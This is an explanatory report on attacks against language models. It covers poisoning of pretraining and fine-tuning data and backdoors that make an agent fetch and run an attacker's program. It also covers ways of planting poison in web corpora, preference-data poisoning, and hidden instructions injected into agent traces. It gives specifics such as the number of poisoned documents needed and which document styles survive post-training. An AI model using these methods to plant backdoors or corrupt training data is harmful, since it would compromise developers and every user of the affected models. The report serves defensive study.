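# Training-time and inference-time vulnerabilities of large language models: which layers information attacks can reach

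## How information enters a language model, in training and in use

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Chatbots run on such models, and so do agents, which connect a model to tools so that its output can send an email or change a file. A model's output depends on the text it learned from and the text it is given when it answers. Much of both comes from people neither the developer nor the user knows. An information attack is an attempt to change what a model says or does by controlling some of that text or other data.

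Information enters the system at several places and stays in some of them. Each such place is a *layer*: the training data, for instance, or the store of notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. (Engineers also speak of the layers of a neural network, meaning successive stages of arithmetic inside the model. That is a different thing.)

### The parts of the system, in order

A language model first takes in information during pretraining, the largest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, more than any staff could read. Developers scrape this text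 from a wide range of sources, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding text to the pretraining data.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to behave like an assistant. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had people write ideal answers to sample requests and trained the model on them. People also compared answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict which ones they preferred. The language model then generated its own answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards those the reward model scored highly. Post-training datasets are far smaller than the web data used in pretraining and of much better quality. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately collect them from a large number of people rather than a small trusted group.

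All this training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Whatever the model learned, good or bad, is stored in the weights, and it no longer uses the training data when it runs. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify; others keep them and sell access to the model over the internet. Downloaded weights may come with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for some purpose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without modifying the base weights. An attacker can therefore reach this layer without altering the training data.

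Post-training also teaches the model to play a default character, the Assistant persona. This persona is part of the model's weights rather than a separate file, but the text of a conversation can shift it, so it depends on both training and use.

When the model is in use, its weights no longer change. It reads its context, which is all the text before it when it writes its next words. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial assistant. The operator supplies a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, which tells the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks for a company's net income in one quarter of 2020, gets a figure, and then asks about its operating cash flow. Before the model answers, the surrounding software searches a store of documents and adds two that look relevant to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The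 user sees a chat, but the model receives one long string of text written by the operator, the user, whoever wrote the documents, and the model itself in its earlier answer.

Memory and tools add text to the model's context. Memory consists of notes that the software saves in one conversation and puts into the context of later ones. Tools let an agent search the web, run code or read a mailbox. The results are added to the context, and the model uses them to choose its next step. Tools also increase the harm that an attack at any other layer can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

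Data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of deployed models to this fact. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website passes the text of a form to its database and the database executes part of that text as a command. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, in which developers train the model to rank its sources, with system instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. But the model learns this ranking only as a tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

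### Weights and context in two lines

Write D for the training data and θ (the Greek letter theta) for the weights. Training and use then take one line each:

θ = Train(D)

y ~ p_θ(y | context)

Training is a procedure that turns data into weights. In use, the weights assign a probability to every possible output y given the context, and the running model draws one output according to those probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. The model draws its output token by token, so the lower line is shorthand for a product:

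p_θ(y | context) = p_θ(y₁ | context) × p_θ(y₂ | context, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | context, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token joins the context for the next one. Whatever tilts the opening words of an answer also tilts the rest.

A training-time attack changes the model's parameters θ, usually by changing the training data D. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) writes the attacker's contribution as a change ΔD and limits it with a budget, such as a maximum number of poisoned samples, because a realistic attacker controls only a small fraction of the dataset. The attacker can also alter the weights directly, without changing the data. In an inference-time attack, the parameters are frozen and the attacker can change only the context.

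Villa and colleagues make the same split, drawing on cryptography, where a claim of security means little unless the attacker's powers are specified. They describe an AI system as two algorithms, LEARN and INFER. LEARN turns a body of data into a model, and INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. (Their "context" is narrower than in this report and covers only what the application supplies alongside the user's prompt.) A set of flags records what the attacker can do, such as inject material into LEARN, inject it into INFER, or see the inside of the model. A defence that holds against one combination of powers may fail against another.

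The names "training-time" and "inference-time" are slightly misleading, because the distinction depends on whether the attacker changed θ or the context, not on when the attack happened. Editing a file of weights a year after training ended is a training-time attack. Planting a document in a company's search index is an inference-time attack, even though specialists call it retrieval poisoning.

### Whom a change reaches, and for how long

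The model uses θ to compute every answer, so a change to θ reaches every user of that model. The change lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and further training of the same model may not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Such a change can affect many people because a small number of foundation models, the large general-purpose ones, support many applications by other companies. A change to the context reaches only the conversations that contain it. Villa and colleagues therefore classify poisoning and backdoors as persistent, and jailbreaks and prompt injection as transient, meaning confined to one interaction or session.

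An attack through the context leaves the weights θ unchanged, but it lasts as long as its source does, which may be a minute or may be years. To use invented figures, if a doctored web page turns up in one search out of ten thousand and an assistant runs ten million searches a day, the page enters a thousand conversations a day until someone takes it down. A system prompt appears at the start of every conversation in an application. A malicious memory entry can also affect a user's later sessions, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note.

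A change to θ can also alter the model for every user while almost none of them see its effects. A backdoor, for example, is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. If θ′ denotes the altered weights, p_θ′(y | context) is nearly the same as p_θ(y | context) for contexts without the trigger, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. The two distributions differ when the trigger is present. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the older literature on classifiers that need control over both the training data and the input at the time of use.

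Developers train models partly on text that other models wrote, so a corrupted output from one model can end up in another's training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that without a record of where such text came from, errors and traces of attacks can reinforce themselves from one round of training to the next.

### Four questions for every layer

For each layer, it helps to ask who can write to it, whom a change affects, how long the change lasts, and how a defender can find and remove it.

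Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four powers an attacker can have over a generative system: control of its training data, control of the model, the ability to query it, and control of resources, such as web pages, that it reads while running. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead list seven types of attacker, from an anonymous user who can only enter text to an insider with access to logs, prompts and deployment settings. They stress that one person can hold several of these roles in turn. An attacker might start as an ordinary user, alter a public page, wait for an agent to retrieve it, and use the agent's behaviour to gain more access.

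The weights and the context differ most in how easily a change can be found and removed. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Survey of Emerging Threats and Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (De Maio, Di Gisi and colleagues, 2025) reports that weaknesses from training are hard to detect afterwards because they are embedded in the parameters and often look just like intended behaviour. Weights contain no line that an engineer can read and delete, whereas a context is text that defenders can read if they kept a copy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend logging which documents the system retrieved, what the model passed to its tools and which version of the model was running, because a record of questions and answers alone does not show where a bad instruction came from. Depending on the incident, the repair may be to quarantine stored memories, retrain the model or withdraw it.

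| Layer | Who can write to it | Whom a change reaches | How long it lasts | How a defender finds and removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Every user of the model | Until retraining or replacement | Filters before training; tests of behaviour afterwards, then retraining |
| Post-training data | The developer, annotators, suppliers of datasets | Every user of that version | Until retraining or replacement | Audits of the examples; comparison with the earlier version |
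| Weights | The developer, and anyone who can alter or fine-tune a copy | Every user of that copy | Until someone replaces the copy | Checks that the file matches the original; a clean copy |
| Assistant persona | The developer, through post-training; participants, through the conversation | Every user, or one conversation | As long as the weights, or the conversation | Tests of behaviour; retraining, or a fresh conversation |
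| System prompt | The operator of the application | Every user of the application | Until the operator edits it | Reading it and rewriting it |
| User messages | The user | That conversation | The conversation | Logs and filters; a fresh conversation |
| Retrieved content | Whoever can edit the source | Every conversation that retrieves it | As long as the source stays available | Logs of retrieved documents; deletion or blocking |
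| Memory | The user, and outside text that the system saves | Later sessions, and other users if they share the store | Until someone deletes the entry | Inspection and deletion of entries |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the tool or the material it returns | Every task that uses the result | As long as the tool or its source stays corrupted | Logs of tool calls; disconnection |

Most layers are either hard for outsiders to reach or fairly easy to repair. A stranger can easily send a chatbot a message, but closing the conversation gets rid of it. Few people can alter a company's weights file, and the company can restore a clean copy if it has one. Pretraining data are an exception, because the public can add to them and they are very expensive to clean once the model has learned from them. Checking the weights file does not help, because it can confirm only that the weights are the ones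 the developer released, not that the developer's data were sound.

### From poisoning and evasion to the current taxonomies

The distinction between attacks on training and attacks on use is older than language models. Early research on machine-learning security focused on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. Researchers used "poisoning" for attacks that corrupt the data a classifier learns from, and "evasion" for attacks that alter a trained classifier's input without changing the classifier, as when small changes to a stop sign lead a vision system to label it a speed-limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

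Evasion only partly carries over to language models, because altered text in a context can carry a whole instruction, with a goal and steps towards it, whereas the altered stop sign produces a wrong label. The 2025 NIST taxonomy therefore treats generative systems separately from predictive ones. For generative systems, it replaces evasion with direct prompting attacks, which come from the user, and indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. It keeps the boundary between training and inference, which it calls a major division. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, 2026, for public comment until December 18. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. It also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI".

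De Maio and colleagues add deployment as a third phase, for weaknesses that arise between the model and its surroundings, which include interfaces to other programs, plug-ins and the screens that users see. This addition is useful because the two lines of notation end with the output y, and much of the damage an agent can do depends on what the surrounding software does with y. Of the papers they selected, 39 dealt with inference, 18 with training and only 10 with deployment. They attribute the smaller number on training to its computing costs. The counts are a rough guide at best, because they focused on neglected topics and covered well-known ones such as prompt injection only briefly.

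Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the process more finely, into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and maintenance. They justify the finer division by pointing out that specialists use "poisoning" for attacks on pretraining data, post-training data, document stores, tool descriptions, memories and even the benchmarks that measure a model. These targets have different owners and need different repairs, so a defender learns very little from the word alone. The eight stages are compatible with the two lines, since they subdivide D and the context and add what happens before and after.

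Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks by the direction of influence between data and models rather than by when they occur. Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks all fall into one class, "data to model". This reveals links that a division by timing hides; for instance, poisoning a model can make it easier for an outsider to work out whose records were in the training set. But it also groups attacks that end with the conversation with attacks that may outlast several product releases, and anyone deciding what to clean up will want to separate the two. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) catalogues only inference-time attacks, in 2,521 groups. It sets aside another 414 types of training-phase attack because they presuppose a fundamentally different attacker, one with access to the training pipeline or the weights.

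### Integrity and confidentiality

Some attacks on language models target confidentiality. An attacker may try to recover passages of the training data, find out whether a given record was in it, copy the model by querying it many times, or extract a secret system prompt. NIST files these attacks under privacy, and they have their own defences, such as keeping private records out of the training data. The subject here is integrity, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend. NIST puts jailbreaks under a separate heading, misuse, but a jailbreak also makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, so it counts as an attack on integrity here. An attack on integrity can also breach confidentiality, as when an injected instruction steals a private file by changing what an agent does so that it mails the file out. Villa and colleagues list confidentiality as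 the target of prompt injection and integrity as the target of jailbreaks, though both work by steering the model's output.

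## Poisoned pretraining data

Early deep learning datasets held thousands of carefully chosen examples, whereas nobody checks most of the web text in a pretraining corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) explains that developers accept this because large neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their training data, and noisy data can even make them better at handling unfamiliar input. This tolerance gives little protection against deliberate error, because random errors largely cancel out while an attacker's documents all push the model in the same direction. The paper cites earlier attacks that worked with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned.

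In an attack on pretraining data, the developer still runs the training, and the attacker may know nothing about the methods used. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this data poisoning, and use "model poisoning" only when the attacker also controls the training procedure. Their measures for judging an attack include how often it succeeds, whether the model otherwise performs as before, how much data the attacker had to change, and whether the effect outlasts further training.

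### How a model learns a rare association

For a document made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the model's penalty for poor prediction during pretraining, called the loss, is

loss = −[log p_θ(x₁) + log p_θ(x₂ | x₁) + log p_θ(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss. In the simplest backdoor attack, each poisoned document contains the trigger followed by an example of the target behaviour. A model that has not been trained on this combination gives it a very low probability, so the loss and the resulting change to the weights are both large.

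A rare trigger helps the attacker. A false claim about a famous company competes with everything else in the corpus about that company, but no clean document shows the model what normally follows a string that appears only in the poisoned documents. Training can therefore change the model's predictions a great deal in contexts that contain the trigger and hardly at all in others, which is why the model behaves as usual in ordinary tests.

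The same reasoning suggests that the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share of the corpus. Training adjusts the weights after each batch of documents. If one document in a batch of B is poisoned, it supplies roughly 1/B of that batch's adjustment. Adding clean documents to the corpus creates more batches but doesn't change that fraction.

A good objection to this is that models forget, so the more clean text a model trains on between poisoned documents, the more chance the association has to fade. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data, and for some years researchers assumed it was the percentage.

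### A near-constant number of documents

In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of some 1,700 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, their task would get harder as training corpora grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what were then the largest pretraining poisoning experiments. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch at four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters). At each size, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, named after a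 2022 study of how to spend a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They compared each model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

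With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the rise in perplexity was above 200. The 250 documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the arithmetic is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack worked about equally well on both. In each run, the backdoor took hold after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

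Full pretraining runs are expensive, so the team studied other factors on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. In these experiments, the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. When the team varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model mostly ignored strings that only resembled the trigger, and its scores on eight standard tests changed by at most one percentage point.

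But the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that learning the association takes a certain number of successive updates, however many poisoned examples each update uses. In a related test, they took copies of Pythia saved at three points in training and trained them on only poisoned examples. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. This supports the main result, although four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250.

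Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Its success rate fell over at least 1,700 additional steps, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they did not conclude which features make a backdoor last.

Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English. This cut the success rate almost to zero. The test slightly favoured the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, but it shows that a backdoor can work perfectly at the end of pretraining and be gone before release. They state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

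Fine-tuning gave the same pattern as pretraining. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to the formula they fitted to these runs, a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about a sixth.

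The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, mattered much more. Lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means the number hardly changes with the amount of clean data when the training recipe stays the same.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

Gibberish is a nuisance, and post-training might well have removed it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, asking whether poisoned pretraining data alone could make a finished agent take a harmful action on its user's computer.

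In one experiment, researchers trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. This post-training used only clean data and had three stages: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The attack counted as a success if the agent issued a command that would fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. With such a backdoor, the attacker can change the program at any time without touching the model again.

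The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it at run time, such as on a web page. The other was a kind of text that occurs naturally on the target's own machines. The rare string requires the attacker to have access to both the training data and the context, while the natural trigger requires access only to the training data, because the victim brings the trigger into the context by asking for help with everyday work. The model also learned the general pattern of the natural trigger. After the first stage of post-training, the attack's success rate against the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% on instances of the trigger that had never appeared in the poisoned data and 92.2% on instances that had.

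The table gives the results for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Natural trigger, 32 attempts (range over three runs) | Natural trigger, one attempt | Injected trigger, 32 attempts | Injected trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

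For their headline figures, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and that the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable from the attacker's side, but the one-attempt figures are the right measure of the risk in any single encounter. With one attempt, the success rate was 50.9% instead of 92.7% for the largest model, and 1.8% instead of 10.5% when the attacker had to inject the trigger.

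In one of the runs with an injected trigger, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded at the largest size. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 73% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.0396)³²) would have had at least one success in 32 attempts. The actual share was 20%, so the attack must have worked mostly on a minority of prompts and had little or no effect on the others.

Some of the gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, may come from the test prompts. Prompts with the natural trigger were setup requests, where a command that downloads and runs a program would fit. Prompts with the injected trigger were unrelated chores such as searching files and logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

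The poison was the cause, since models trained on the clean corpus never issued the command, with or without the trigger. Without the trigger, poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of responses. On general tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so a developer would not have noticed the poisoning from capability scores.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage usually strengthened it. That stage taught the models the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands, and most of them could seldom act on the association until they had learned it. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

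The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. All the figures above come from documents that stated the association in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent reached only 3.2% at the largest size with the natural trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model something like a fact, which post-training does not target, while an imitated conversation teaches a pattern of response that later training overwrites. A filter that looks only for text resembling chat transcripts would miss the more effective prose documents.

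### Number and percentage compared

The two studies' findings about scale do not necessarily conflict, because the studies held different things fixed. Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference when the corpus grew with the model and the number of poisoned documents stayed the same, so that the poisoned percentage fell. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were far more vulnerable, but they used the same corpus for all three model sizes, so an equal percentage was also an equal number. Their main experiment shows the effect of increasing model size alone, and it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage.

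The amounts of poison also differed greatly. In the second study, 0.1% of the corpus was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 used in the first. The documents were shorter, at around 200 tokens each, but they still totaled about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the first study.

Hu and colleagues tested smaller numbers of poisoned documents in an appendix. They made five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the finished agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents and an injected trigger, the largest model issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 responses.

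The runs closest to the earlier design used 50,000 poisoned documents and an injected trigger, with larger corpora for larger models. The success rates should have been about equal if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and should have fallen steadily if only their percentage mattered, because the poisoned share dropped from 0.07% to 0.01%. The actual rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, which fits neither prediction. But each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiment three runs of the same configuration could differ by 30 percentage points or more, so these results do not settle whether number or percentage matters for agents.

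The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one simple behaviour, measured before post-training. A more complicated behaviour that had to survive post-training took far more poisoned data, and nobody has yet established whether the required amount stays constant as corpora grow. The trade press nevertheless treats the figure as a general rule. For example, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) introduces the subject with the claim that fewer than 300 poisoned files will mislead a large language model.

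### How far the results extend to frontier models

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning should become easier as corpora grow, because attackers have more places to insert text and need hardly any more of it. Hu and colleagues report that attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, and they expect the problem to be at least as severe in commercial models.

Both conclusions extrapolate well beyond the data. The largest model in either study had 13 billion parameters. The estimate mentioned earlier, 11 trillion tokens for a model of 520 billion parameters, implies a corpus about 42 times larger than the largest one Souly and colleagues used. In such a corpus, 250 of their documents would make up about 0.000004%. The success rate may well stay constant down to that level, but none of these experiments tested a proportion close to it. *A Solvable Theory of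 Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with four sizes of model, sensitivity to poison depended on how far training had progressed as well as on model size, so a curve fitted at one stage of training may not hold at another.

Larger models do not always retain more of the effect of poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a corpus containing short texts that praised one company over a rival, without using a trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the models' preference for the favoured company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of this increase, and more of it in the larger models, leaving 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

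This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, and the missing trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary text often discusses well-known companies, so clean training is much more likely to correct a bias about them than an association with a trigger string that never appears in that text. The models were also smaller and the post-training was different, so other explanations remain possible.

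One result from the same experiment supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the effect before fine-tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The larger models also had larger corpora, so the same percentage gave the largest model 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

The effect of post-training is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues used a real but small pipeline, with about 140,000 examples in the first stage, 9,369 pairs of answers in the second and 200 tasks in the third. Many developers now also train on selected high-quality data after the main pretraining run, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether poison would survive that phase.

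The target behaviours were also simple, since gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command each require the same response every time. A backdoor that wrote subtly flawed code suited to each project would be more dangerous, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant one.

The combined evidence is good enough that developers should not rely on the size of a corpus to dilute an attack, but it does not establish how many poisoned documents an attack on a frontier model would require.

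### Getting text into a real corpus

In both backdoor studies, the researchers added the poisoned text directly to the prepared training data. An outside attacker would have to get it onto web pages that a developer collects, and then past the developer's filters.

Carlini and colleagues were the first to examine this step closely, and they found two ways to poison a dataset. One applies to image datasets, which publishers distribute as lists of web addresses from which users download the images. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. For 60 dollars a year, a buyer could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the widely used dataset LAION-400M. In a simulated attack, 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model misidentify a chosen image 60% of the time. The team bought some of the domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads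 that an attacker could have poisoned. Text corpora are usually distributed as stored copies, which a later change of domain ownership cannot alter.

Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but datasets use periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever was on each page when they were taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits to these predictable snapshots could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They based the estimate on records of past edits and made none themselves. Because it ignores limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on abusive accounts, they doubted that a real attacker would reach it. The median for other languages was higher, at 8.2%.

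They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed domains in two of the image datasets, and found none. After they reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added digital fingerprints that let users check whether a picture has changed.

Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern corpus, 0.067% of the documents in one recent example, Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues therefore asked about the open web in general, and in particular about the comments that readers leave under articles. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach the training data as a product of three steps:

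0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The success rate per page is the product of three factors: the share of 181,857 sampled web pages that had comments, the share of planted comments that survived when software stripped each page down to its main text, and the share of those that passed the language and quality filters used to build Dolma 3. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

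Their figure is probably too high. They worked on saved copies of pages, to avoid harming real sites, so no moderator or spam filter could remove anything. Many comment sections also require an account. By their count of comment platforms, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form open to anyone. If an attacker could use only those, the estimate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of pages would rise to around 800,000. On the other hand, they tested only one set of filters, and another developer's might let more through.

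Other ways of getting text into pretraining data turned out not to work. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on web pages and found no advertisers' text in what a crawler would store, because the advertisements load separately from the page.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. The kind of gibberish used in the backdoor experiments survived such rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, and a rare trigger string survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore stop most attacks like the one that needed 250 documents. It would probably do less against poison written as ordinary prose, which worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiments, although they did not test rewriting.

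Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is an open attempt to poison pretraining data. It asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted training text. Its stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). A source told the technology news site *The Register* that the group's members work for major US AI companies and that the corrupted text is computer code containing logic errors and other bugs.

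Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no trigger and aims to make models worse at everything they do with code. Its effect depends on how much faulty code a corpus contains relative to sound code, so the finding that a few hundred documents are enough for a backdoor does not carry over. Landymore reports that it is unclear how many site owners will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the material out. The campaign's effect on any model is unknown.

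The idea still attracts popular interest. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. The article opens with a success, a false report of Donald Trump's death that appeared in a search engine's AI summary, but this is not evidence that anyone had altered a model's weights.

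## Poisoned fine-tuning data and altered model files

Poisoned text on a web page has to get past a developer's filters and then survive all the training that follows pretraining. An attacker can avoid much of this by altering the smaller datasets used in post-training or the finished weights file. Fewer people can modify these, but a change there is followed by less training on clean data that could undo it.

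### How post-training data shape the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models supply example conversations, and the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally count only the tokens the assistant wrote:

loss = −log p_θ(answer | everything before it)

Each fine-tuning example pairs a situation with the response the model should give. A backdoor likewise pairs a trigger with a response, so whoever writes the examples can specify a backdoor directly.

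Human feedback acts less directly, through the reward model that learns from annotators' comparisons. A common loss for a single comparison, which falls as the preferred answer's lead in score grows, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the request, y₁ the answer the annotator preferred, y₂ the other answer, r the reward model's score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose a few annotators always prefer the worse answer when a request mentions a certain product. If the reward model picks up that pattern, reinforcement learning will push the language model towards bad answers that no annotator wrote or even saw. Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked this stage with poisoned preference data in *Best-of-venom* (2024).

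For this attack to work, the false comparisons have to outweigh honest ones on similar requests. The language model also has to produce the behaviour the attacker wants at least occasionally during training, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually does. Someone who can alter the reward model's weights does not need to outweigh the honest comparisons.

Outsiders can reach some post-training data, although most of it is private and Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that attackers need inside access. Developers fine-tune on public datasets, and ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that an attacker can contribute poisoned examples to one of these. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents at work, which contain whatever those agents came across. Insiders can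 also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them.

### Poisoned recordings of agents

A trace is a recording of what an agent observed at each step and what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers let a strong "teacher" model browse websites or use tools, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tests three ways to corrupt this process.

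In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the training examples. In the second attack, the attacker publishes a backdoored model, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, environment poisoning, the attacker plants hidden instructions in a web page or a tool's output, which requires no access to the dataset or the model. The teacher model follows the instructions while collecting traces, and its recorded mistake becomes a training example for the student, so an injection that would have affected one session also affects the student's weights.

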